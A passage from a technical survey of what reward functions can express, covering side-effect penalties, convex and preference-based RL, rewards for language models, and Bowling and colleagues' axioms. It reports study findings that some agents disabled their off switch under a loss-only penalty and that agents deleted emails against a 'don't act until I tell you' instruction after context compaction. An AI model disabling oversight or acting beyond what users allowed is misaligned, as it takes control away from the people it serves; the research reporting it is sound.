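Suppose the robot can reach all ten rooms of a building from the workshop, but only four from the locked storeroom. If the state is just the robot's position and there is no discounting, entering the storeroom has a penalty of 0.6β. In a building where the storeroom has an ordinary door, the robot can still reach all ten rooms, so the penalty is zero. The designer can use the same formula in both buildings, although the agent has to learn which rooms it can reach. As with the penalty for a broken promise, a valuable enough parcel would outweigh this one, and the robot would still enter the locked storeroom. That flexibility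 is sometimes useful because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

The choice of baseline matters. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- The starting state. The agent also receives penalties for changes it didn't cause, so it may interfere to prevent them.
- Inaction from the start. If the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, it may put the vase back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without it.
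- Stepwise inaction, which replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on.

They tested these on small grids. In the sushi world, the agent has to reach a goal without taking a dish off a belt before a customer can eat it. In the vase world, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt and shouldn't put it back. In the box world, it has to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner. The table shows whether agents with discounted relative reachability behaved as intended.

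| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction from the start | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, failed in the box world with every baseline. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, so both received the maximum penalty. This penalty is also the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

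These tests show which incentives each design creates, but the conditions favoured the method. The researchers chose β using the designer's true measure of performance, which the agent never saw, and supplied a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing. The method also calculates reachability between all pairs of states, which means a million pairs in a world with 1,000 states.

Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car loses no options. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a reference point that Kosoy suggested in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. This might suit the car better than doing nothing.

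### Scaling up the penalty

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. Instead of reachability, it measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn other, auxiliary rewards:

penalty = λ × the average over auxiliary rewards i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

They tested it in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells and may destroy unrelated green patterns along the way. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward from a network trained to compress the agent's view into one number. The table compares the results with those of a PPO agent without the penalty.

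| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create cells, fewer green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary auxiliary reward was enough to reduce side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once, so almost any of those goals can be used to detect the damage. A cruder penalty for any difference from the initial state reduced side effects further in two of the static tasks, but its agent usually earned no reward when other cells appeared at random.

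The main tests used the environments the agents had trained in. In separate runs on the first task, the penalty also reduced side effects when every episode took place in a new environment, which is better evidence that it can work in unfamiliar ones. But the result was sensitive to λ, and at high values the agent stopped moving.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the general idea, averaging losses over several value functions and using the stepwise baseline, but doesn't penalise improvements. However, in one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents with undiscounted relative reachability disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites another approach, by Grinsztajn and colleagues,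 in which an agent uses the order in which observations usually occur to learn which actions are reversible.

A penalty for actual harm is easier to apply to language models, though it doesn't protect options themselves. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents whose favours to one another could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the harm rate from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps. The rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less.

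### Half the time in each place

The second kind of value concerns how an agent spreads its behaviour. Suppose a robot guards two gates, East and West, and its owner wants it to spend half its time at each. Let x be the share of time at East, and let r_E and r_W be the rewards per step at the two gates. The average reward is

x·r_E + (1 − x)·r_W = r_W + x(r_E − r_W)

This is linear in x. If r_E is larger, the robot should always be at East, and if r_W is larger, it should always be at West. If they are equal, every division of its time is equally good, so no choice of rewards makes one half the single best share. The expected return is also linear in the discounted counts m, and *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats the two cases together.

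Memory lets the owner reward the robot for changing gates, much as the van earned a reward for taking the other road. But thieves could predict a robot that alternates, so the owner may want it to toss a fair coin every hour. No reward for histories can make this the only optimal policy. Each history has a fixed return, and the expected return from tossing coins is an average of the returns of several deterministic plans, so the best of those plans is at least as good. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

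One remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p log p

With three moves, the entropy H is log 3 (about 1.10) if the agent plays each move equally often, and 0 if it always plays the same one. If the moves otherwise earn the same reward, the entropy bonus makes equal probabilities the only optimum. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that such a bonus makes the objective a strictly concave function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that objectives with an added term of this general kind can express a task that reward machines cannot.

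### Solving the problem with changing rewards

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, maximised the entropy of the states an agent visits instead of the entropy of its actions. With no other reward, the agent tries to spread its time as evenly as possible across states, so that it explores the whole world. Zahavy and colleagues study the general problem, convex reinforcement learning, in which an agent minimises a convex function f(d) of its shares of time d. Special cases include maximising entropy, imitating an expert's shares of time, and ordinary reinforcement learning, where f is linear.

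As the two gates show, no fixed Markov reward is enough for every such problem. Hazan and colleagues therefore use a sequence of rewards:

1. Estimate how the current mixture of policies divides its time.
2. Set the reward for each state to the slope of the objective at that point. For entropy this is −log d(s), apart from a constant, so neglected states have higher rewards.
3. Use an ordinary algorithm to find the best policy for that reward.
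4. Add this policy to the mixture and repeat.

Suppose all policies have equal weight and the guard's first policy is to stay at East. West then has a much higher reward, so the second policy is to stay at West, and the mixture is half and half. The rewards are now equal, so the third policy could be either one. If it is East again, the mixture spends two-thirds of its time there, and the rewards become 0.41 for East and 1.10 for West, so the fourth policy is West. The share of time at East goes 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on, approaching one half, even though none of these rewards makes an even split the unique optimum.

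Zahavy and colleagues describe the process as a game between the agent and an opponent that sets the rewards. They prove that the average of the agent's policies approaches a solution, and that any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can play the agent's part. Their paper's title is therefore accurate only if the reward may change during training.

The guarantees can be weak in practice. For smooth objectives, Hazan and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth, because its slope is infinite at a state the agent never visits, and their correction for this makes the bound grow with the number of states. For 100 states and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound is about 25 million rounds, and each round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. This is the worst case, and the example with two gates took only two rounds.

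Rewards that change during training can also encourage diverse behaviour. The DIAYN algorithm trains several policies, or "skills", to visit different states. In state s, skill z receives log p(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z | s) is the probability that skill z is the one being followed, given s. With two equally likely skills, a state that only one of them visits gives that skill 0.69, while a state that both visit equally gives 0. The rewards therefore change when either skill changes its behaviour. Zahavy and colleagues show that GAIL, a method for imitating an expert, minimises the same quantity that DIAYN maximises, with the agent and the expert as the two skills. Only the minimisation is a convex problem, so their convergence guarantee doesn't cover DIAYN.

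### One run or many

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of policies. The agent picks one at random and follows it for the whole run. The guard would toss a coin at the start of each shift and stay at one gate until the end. Over many shifts it would spend half its time at each gate, but during any single shift it would neglect one of them.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that most earlier work scores the average over infinitely many runs, although agents are often judged on a few runs or just one. The table shows the difference for a guard with a two-hour shift. Entropy is in bits, so an even split scores 1.

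| Policy | Entropy of the average shares | Average entropy of each run's shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change gates after an hour | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin every hour | 1 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin at the start | 1 | 0 |

The same difference arose between fair chances and fair shares when the parent gave out doughnuts. With an ordinary reward, the two calculations always agree because the return is linear. With a convex objective, Mutti and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong one is at most proportional to 1/√n for n runs, so reducing this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs.

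Memory is useful again if the value depends on a single run, because each history then has its own score, which the designer can give as a reward at the end. If the value depends on the average over infinitely many runs, memory adds nothing, because for every policy with memory, some stationary policy spends the same average share of time in each state.

Mutti and colleagues tested the single-run case in three very small worlds, calculating the best policies exactly instead of training agents. In one world with three states and six steps, the best policy with memory divided its time evenly among the states in every run. The policy that was best on average chose actions at random in all three states and sometimes divided its time unevenly. They found similar losses in an investment problem and an imitation problem.

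They warn that the single-run problem can be much harder, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially, which limits any full state augmentation. But if the score depends only on the share of time spent in each state, the agent needs to remember only its current state and how often it has visited each one. For six steps among three states, this reduces 729 possible sequences to 28 possible sets of final counts. The reduction isn't enough in larger worlds, since 100 states and 100 steps allow more than 10⁵⁸ possible sets of counts.

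Newer research focuses on larger or less certain problems. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes earlier methods whose guarantees depend on the complexity of the approximation they use, not on the number of states and actions. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a robust version of the problem, but its basic objective still applies the utility function to expected shares of time. This objective suits an agent that explores over thousands of runs to collect data, but is a poor fit for a guard whose owner cares about tonight's shift or a medical treatment that each patient receives once.

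## Language models: rewards for whole answers and learned preferences

Suppose a user asks a language model for an essay and accepts either British or American spelling, as long as the model doesn't mix them. A Markov reward can express this preference, though it couldn't express the similar task of the robot that had to keep moving in one direction. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its state is the prompt plus everything written so far. By the last token the state contains the whole essay, so the reward for that step can depend on every spelling in it.

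*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out this model of text generation. Each token is an action, the next state is the old text with the token added, and the reward is zero until the model ends its answer. With no discounting, the return is

G = R(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y the complete answer. R can be any function, so it can rank complete answers in any order. This works because two different texts never lead to the same state. Text is a tree-shaped world, the exception that Skalse and Abate noted to their theorem about risk. The designer doesn't need a detailed map of it, since a program, a person or another model can score each answer once it exists.

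This is also current practice. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that "nearly all" frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, and that the reward typically comes once, at the end. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating state values, uses the same set-up. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) mentions a partial exception, in which some implementations keep γ slightly below 1 to make their estimates of each token's contribution less noisy, but leave the final reward undiscounted.

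*RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the standard for models that reason about images. It passes the final reward back through the answer with a discount factor that is always below 1 but rises wherever the model's attention returns to the image. This changes only how training divides the credit. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 66.6% on a test of visual hallucination after this training, compared with 62.8% after standard training.

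Discounting the final reward would favour short answers. At γ = 0.999, a correct 500-token answer would earn 0.61, while a correct 2,000-token answer would earn 0.14. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be a simple way to control length, but few researchers have tried it.

### The length tax

Discounting is more common when a language model works as an agent over many turns and earns rewards along the way. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on tasks in simulated apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switching off two others. After every turn, the method runs the task's automatic checks and gives the agent a reward equal to half the change in the fraction of checks passed. A fully successful run also earns 1 at the end. Without discounting, every successful run totals 1.5, however many turns it takes, and the agent gains nothing by breaking a check and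 then passing it again.

Ma and colleagues prove that, with discounting, an extra turn that leaves the environment unchanged lowers the credit of every earlier turn by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. At γ = 0.95, this "length tax" is 5% per turn. A final reward of 1 contributes 0.70 to the first turn's credit in an eight-turn run, but only 0.46 in a 16-turn run. The reduction is the same whether the agent wastes the extra turn or uses it to look up something it needs.

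The training method compares a group of attempts at the same task. When all of them succeed, their total scores are equal, so only the credit for individual turns can distinguish them. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92–94% of these all-successful groups. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the share fell to 5–16%.

The table shows success rates on the standard test set, averaged over three training runs. In the middle column, discounting applied only to groups in which every attempt succeeded.

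| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.95 only if all attempts succeed | γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 74.3% | 78.7% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to agents skipping steps that harder tasks require. On the hardest tasks, discounting cut the 9-billion-parameter model's average run from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. They describe easy tasks as almost unaffected, which is true of the smallest model, but the 9-billion model's success rate on them fell from 95.2% to 88.6%. The middle column suggests that rewarding the shortest success accounts for about half the loss at 9 billion parameters, a third at 35 billion and none at 4 billion.

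GiGPO, an older method, uses a discount factor of γ = 0.95 by default. When Ma and colleagues removed the discounting, its success rate rose from 57.0% to 74.4% with the same progress rewards and the largest model.

A designer who wants quick work can charge for length separately. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, describes a penalty of

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

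where x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = ½, for example, the first unit of effort costs 0.83 and the hundredth costs 0.10. The agent therefore has a strong reason to be brief on easy requests and a weaker one to cut short a long task.

### When the agent's memory is summarised

A long task can produce more text than the model can take in at once. In a process called compaction, the software around the model then requests a summary, discards the old text and continues from the summary. After that, the agent's state is no longer the whole text. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the summary becomes part of the agent's new internal state, and that whatever it leaves out no longer reaches the model.

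Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had omitted the instruction.

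Across Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Using a separate program to extract the instructions and attach them to each summary raised this to over 90%. The attached instructions do the same job as the bit that recorded the delivery robot's promise. But an agent may disobey an instruction even when it remembers it. When the user's next message repeated the instruction about the emails, the agent still deleted some in 13 sessions.

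The models in Wang and colleagues' tests were mostly small or open-weight, but stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to rebuild a program. Three rules barred the agents from copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they lost descriptions of what to build.

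More frequent compaction had little effect on the task scores of the two models with the largest memories. An agent can reread its own files to check its progress, but the rules exist only in the text that the summary replaces. A reward that depends only on whether the finished program works would therefore not reflect the loss of the rules.

A designer could calculate the reward from the full transcript and penalise every broken rule, but the agent would still have to act on the summary, like the grid robot that was rewarded for matching its first direction but could observe only its position. Composer 2's training partly addresses this by giving the final reward to every token the model wrote, including its summaries, so the model learns which information to keep. Cursor's researchers found that this led to fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt. But if breaking a rule doesn't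 affect the reward, the training doesn't encourage the model to keep that rule in its summaries.

### Beyond one conversation

Yang and colleagues describe a set-up in which each episode is a single response. Suppose an assistant promises on Monday to check a figure on Friday. The assistant is rewarded for Monday's answer before anyone can know whether it will keep the promise, and Friday's conversation may contain no record of the promise. Or suppose Alice and Bob both want the last appointment at a clinic every week. A reward for each conversation can reflect whether that user was satisfied, but not who went without the appointment the week before.

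Scoring each answer separately also gives a model no reason to vary its answers. Suppose thousands of pupils ask for an essay topic, and their teachers would like the topics to differ. If the French Revolution scores 0.9 and every other topic scores 0.8, the policy with the highest expected reward suggests the French Revolution to every pupil. If all topics scored the same, varied suggestions would only earn the same expected reward as identical ones, as in the example of the guard with two gates.

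The designer could extend the episode to cover several conversations and keep a record that the model can read in each one. This is state augmentation again, but the record would contain information about different users, so privacy is a concern as well as size. To reward variety, the designer only needs to score a group of answers together during training.

### The best of several attempts

Users often need only one good answer out of several, for example when a program can test each attempt at some code. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

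1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This isn't linear in p, so training for the average can produce the wrong policy. Suppose 60% of users who type an ambiguous request mean one thing and 40% another, and the model can't tell which. If it gets one attempt, it should always choose the more common meaning, which is right 60% of the time. If it gets two independent attempts, that policy still succeeds only 60% of the time, but choosing the more common meaning with probability 0.6 on each attempt raises the chance of at least one correct answer to 76%. As with the guard's two gates, no reward that depends on one attempt alone makes this randomized policy the only best one.

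Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train directly for the best of k attempts. Their method samples a group of attempts and adjusts each one's reward according to how the others did. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the adjusted rewards. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, a small improvement in p counts k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much as it would with one attempt. With eight attempts, this factor is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and almost zero for one it solves 90% of the time. In their tests with Gemma 2, an open model, higher values of k helped it solve more of the hard problems, and lowering k during training improved single attempts too.

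Training a model to improve its average result need not worsen its best result across several attempts. Both measures rose throughout Composer 2's training, although some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model's answers on solutions it could already find. The two goals conflict most clearly when the model faces a real ambiguity, because improving one answer doesn't make a second, different answer less useful.

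### Learning a reward for each step

Rewards for whole answers often come from a model trained on human comparisons. An influential early version, by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned a reward for each step instead. People watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one. The method fitted a reward function r̂ so that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / [exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂)]

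where Σ₁ and Σ₂ add up the fitted rewards over each clip. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. The formula has no discounting, which Christiano and colleagues interpret as an assumption that people don't care when things happen within a clip. It also assumes that a clip is worth the sum of its steps.

The van's owner breaks this second assumption. Suppose each clip shows a round trip from North, and the owner always prefers trips that use both roads. Preferring coast–hill to coast–coast implies that the hill road from South has the higher reward, but preferring hill–coast to hill–hill implies that the coast road from South does. If the owner makes both comparisons equally often, the best fit gives the two roads the same reward. It then predicts a 50% chance for each choice, even though the owner always chooses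 the trip that uses both roads, and more data won't correct this.

An unbalanced set of clips is worse. If 90% of these comparisons show vans that left by the coast road, the fitted reward gives a 90% probability that the owner prefers a return by the hill road. It makes the same prediction for vans that left by the hill road, although the owner always prefers hill–coast to hill–hill. The learned reward depends on which clips the designer happened to show, and the designer cannot detect the mistake from the fitted numbers.

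A reward model for whole answers avoids this error because it scores the complete text and doesn't have to divide the score among steps. The error can return with process reward models, which give a language model more detailed feedback by scoring each step of its reasoning. A process reward model can read all the earlier steps, so its scores may depend on history, but somebody still has to decide how to combine the scores.

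### Other models of human judgement

When an agent's state doesn't contain the whole past, one remedy is to give the reward model a memory. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks on scores for whole histories. The network predicts a reward for each step using its memory of earlier steps, and the agent can add that memory to its state. In one task, the agent had to collect a key before a treasure was worth anything. The networks recovered the hidden rewards accurately enough to train good agents, but the scores came from known reward functions, not from people.

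Kim and colleagues (2023) used real human comparisons in *Preference Transformer*. Their model gives each step a reward that depends on the history and adds the rewards with different weights, so a few critical moments can dominate the judgement. It learned several control tasks on which models with equally weighted Markov rewards failed. In the van example, such a model could make the reward for the return trip depend on the road out.

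In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) propose that people judge a clip by its regret rather than its total reward. Regret measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. In a one-week clip of the worn machine, running it earns 1 and repairing it costs 2, so the running clip has the higher total. But at γ = 0.9 repairing is the right decision and has no regret, while running has a regret of about 0.7. An owner who understands the machine may well prefer the repair clip.

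Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did and led to policies that suited people better. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, which comparisons based on sums don't always do.

An agent can still learn the right behavior from a method that mistakes regret for reward. If the method learns a reward of 0 for repairing the worn machine and −0.7 for running it, the agent learns to repair the machine. But these numbers already include the future effects of each action, so they would mislead the agent if the price of a repair changed. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), by Hejna and colleagues, uses the regret model to train a policy without first fitting a reward, though it assumes that a reward function underlies people's choices.

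### Preferences that no reward can represent

Sometimes there isn't one. Suppose three equal groups of users rank answers A, B and C as follows:

- Group 1: A, then B, then C
- Group 2: B, then C, then A
- Group 3: C, then A, then B

Suppose two-thirds of users prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, even when each score is for a whole answer. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. One person can also have cyclic preferences, for example by choosing whichever of two robot movements is better on at least two of three features, such as position, speed and stability.

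*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons directly, without fitting a reward to them. Its Markov decision contest replaces the reward with a preference margin M(z, z′), where z and z′ are state-action pairs. The margin is positive if z is better and negative if z′ is better, and swapping the two reverses its sign. To compare two policies, the method averages M(z, z′) over the state-action pairs z from one policy and z′ from the other, weighted by how often each policy takes them in the long run. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it.

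In the example, any fixed answer loses to another by two to one. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time ties with every policy and is the only optimal one. The same kind of cycle makes equal probabilities the unique optimum in rock, paper, scissors, a result that no reward for histories could produce. It is less clear that users benefit, because each answer has the same average rank across the three groups. Randomising keeps the policy from losing a vote but doesn't make users better off on average.

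Earlier methods for pairwise preferences covered only tasks with a known last step, and some compared entire histories. Colaço Carr and colleagues say such methods have consistently done better than scalar rewards in short interactions. They prove that, for endless tasks, some stationary policy is optimal even among policies with memory, although it may have to choose actions at random. The proof assumes that every stationary deterministic policy eventually settles into the same set of recurring states wherever it starts.

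Under the same assumption, a linear program finds an optimal policy. For a world with 20 states and three actions, the program has 81 variables and 141 constraints, whereas the usual method for solving such a game would have to consider all 3.5 billion deterministic policies. For larger worlds, the paper gives an iterative algorithm whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. It also tests a neural-network version on 13 contests.

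The comparisons in a contest are still between single steps, so the van's owner still has to add the last road to the state. Suppose no policy beats either coast–hill or hill–coast. An equal mixture of the two uses each road from each depot as often as an equal mixture of "always coast" and "always hill", so nothing beats that second mixture either. This is possible only if "always coast" and "always hill" tie with both acceptable policies and with each other, which makes them optimal too.

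## Which assumption each example breaks

Additive discounted reward cannot express the preferences in the earlier sections, but the reasons differ. Some need only added memory, one needs a different discount, and some cannot be expressed even by a reward that depends on the entire history. A theorem by Bowling and colleagues separates these cases by giving the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a preference.

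The theorem concerns the reward hypothesis. In Sutton's full wording, everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute this. They work out what a person's preferences must be like for it to hold, after fixing the wording with several assumptions. Two of these matter most for the earlier cases:

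- A goal is a preference between gambles over finite histories. The environment is not part of the goal and only limits which histories can happen.
- The designer judges policies by their outcomes. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the gamble over histories that it produces is always at least as good.

"Cumulative sum" also has a broad meaning here. Each step t has its own discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, which multiplies all later rewards. The standard objective uses the same γ for every step. A discount of 0 ends an episode, and a discount of 1 everywhere gives the undiscounted total, which also covers average reward because a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total.

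### The five axioms

The first four axioms come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Let A, B and C be gambles over histories.

1. Completeness: the designer prefers A, prefers B, or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
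4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t).

Preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when each history h has a utility u(h) and the designer ranks gambles by their expected utility. The utility can be any function of the history, so these axioms allow preferences that depend on promises, turns and patterns. Preferences must also satisfy the fifth axiom to be represented by a Markov reward.

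### Deriving the fifth axiom

Write t·h for the history that starts with step t and continues with h. A Markov reward r with discount γ(t) gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Apply this to two gambles, A and B, and subtract. The reward r(t) cancels:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

This is the fifth axiom in terms of utilities. To state it in terms of preferences alone, move the negative terms across and divide by 1 + γ(t):

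[u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B)] / [1 + γ(t)] = [u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)] / [1 + γ(t)]

The weights on each side now add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a gamble. The designer must be indifferent between these two:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Suppose history A is worth 10, history B is worth 4, and t is a repair that has a reward of −2. If γ(t) is 0.9, t·A is worth 7 and t·B is worth 1.6. The first gamble has an expected utility of (7 + 0.9 × 4)/1.9 and the second has (1.6 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9, which are both about 5.58. If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses, and the axiom means that the designer doesn't care which history the repair delays.

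The converse also holds. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. The indifference then gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the equation at the start. Preferences therefore satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward with step-dependent discounts represents them. The reward is unique apart from its scale.

Bowling and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding the reward. The designer ranks every single step and every step performed twice, then gives break-even probabilities to measure how far apart they are. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount is

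γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

If taking a step once is worth 2 and taking it twice is worth 3.8, its discount is 1.8/2 = 0.9. A step worth 0 needs a different test, because the same calculation gives 0/0.

The van owner's preferences violate the fifth axiom, because which road home is better depends on the road taken out. A positive γ(t) cannot reverse the owner's preference between the two roads home, and a γ(t) of 0 would make the owner indifferent between them.

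### Two earlier theories

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) questioned whether a fixed discount can represent every rational preference. In the main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to four plans that include jumps. At γ = 0.9, the utilities of those plans and of the low path imply a utility of −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle path, which reverses the order of the two. No other fixed γ below 1 works.

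With a fixed γ, the value of staying one more step before jumping determines the reward for staying. That reward then determines the value of staying forever. If each path has its own discount, the designer can choose both a reward and a discount for each path, and so can fit both values.

Pitis used seven axioms. Four concern gambles, and the other three concern behaviour over time:

- Two policies tie if they produce identical behaviour from the same starting state.
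- Plans are dynamically consistent.
- Following a policy for longer and longer approaches the value of following it forever.

Pitis also assumed that preferences about the future don't depend on the past. The result is a Bellman equation whose discount depends on the state and action. The discount can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the weight on the distant future still approaches zero.

For any fixed γ below 1, a standard Markov decision process can still reproduce the value of this theory's best policy, but it may rank the other policies wrongly. It therefore meets only the weaker of the two standards for expressing a preference.

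Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, needed only one axiom beyond the usual four. Memorylessness requires that someone comparing two futures from the same state can ignore how the agent got there. It gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

where m(t) is any positive multiplier. To get a plain sum, with m(t) = 1, they need a stronger axiom called additivity.

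The difference shows when an agent makes two choices in a row, each between two branches. Suppose the better first branch is worth 1 but multiplies everything afterwards by 0.1, while the worse one is worth 0 and has a multiplier of 1. The second choice is between branches worth 10 and 9. Taking the better branch both times gives 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and taking the worse branch both times gives 0 + 1 × 9 = 9. Memorylessness allows this. With plain sums, the totals would be 11 and 9, and taking the better branch both times would always give the higher total.

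Bowling and colleagues build on both papers. Their fifth axiom is close to memorylessness, but it limits the multiplier to at most 1 and allows it to be 0. They also drop the requirement that the agent sees the full state of the world. Pitis rejects the limit of 1 because the usual argument for it relies on repeating one step forever, and some steps can't be repeated, such as an opening pawn move in chess.

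### The cases side by side

The table shows which axiom or assumption each earlier case breaks when no memory is added to the state. Bowling and colleagues make the assignments marked "authors". Those marked "inferred" follow from their definitions but do not appear in their paper.

| Case | What it breaks | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the same way everywhere | γ-indifference | authors |
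| Preferences about states the agent never reaches | policies judged by outcomes | authors |
| Limits on average totals | independence and continuity | authors |
| Variance penalty | γ-indifference | authors |
| Variance penalty | independence | inferred |
| Keeping a promise | γ-indifference | inferred |
| A promise that outranks any gain | continuity | inferred |
| Fair shares | γ-indifference | inferred |
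| Fair chances | independence | inferred |
| Aims with different discount factors | γ-indifference | inferred |
| Earning at least the rent | γ-indifference | inferred |
| Only the best or worst moment counts | γ-indifference | inferred |
| Eventually reaching a goal | only the fixed γ below 1 | inferred |
| Returning to a place infinitely often | goals defined on finite histories | inferred |
| Keeping a way back open | goals that don't mention the environment | inferred |
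| Unpredictable behaviour | independence | inferred |
| Majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A | transitivity | inferred |

Eventually reaching a goal is the mildest case because it satisfies all five axioms. To express it, we can give the step that reaches the goal a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, and every other step a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. The expected utility of the first n steps is then the probability of reaching the goal within n steps, so a policy that is more likely to ever reach it ranks higher once n is large enough. Alur and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply because it concerns a fixed γ.

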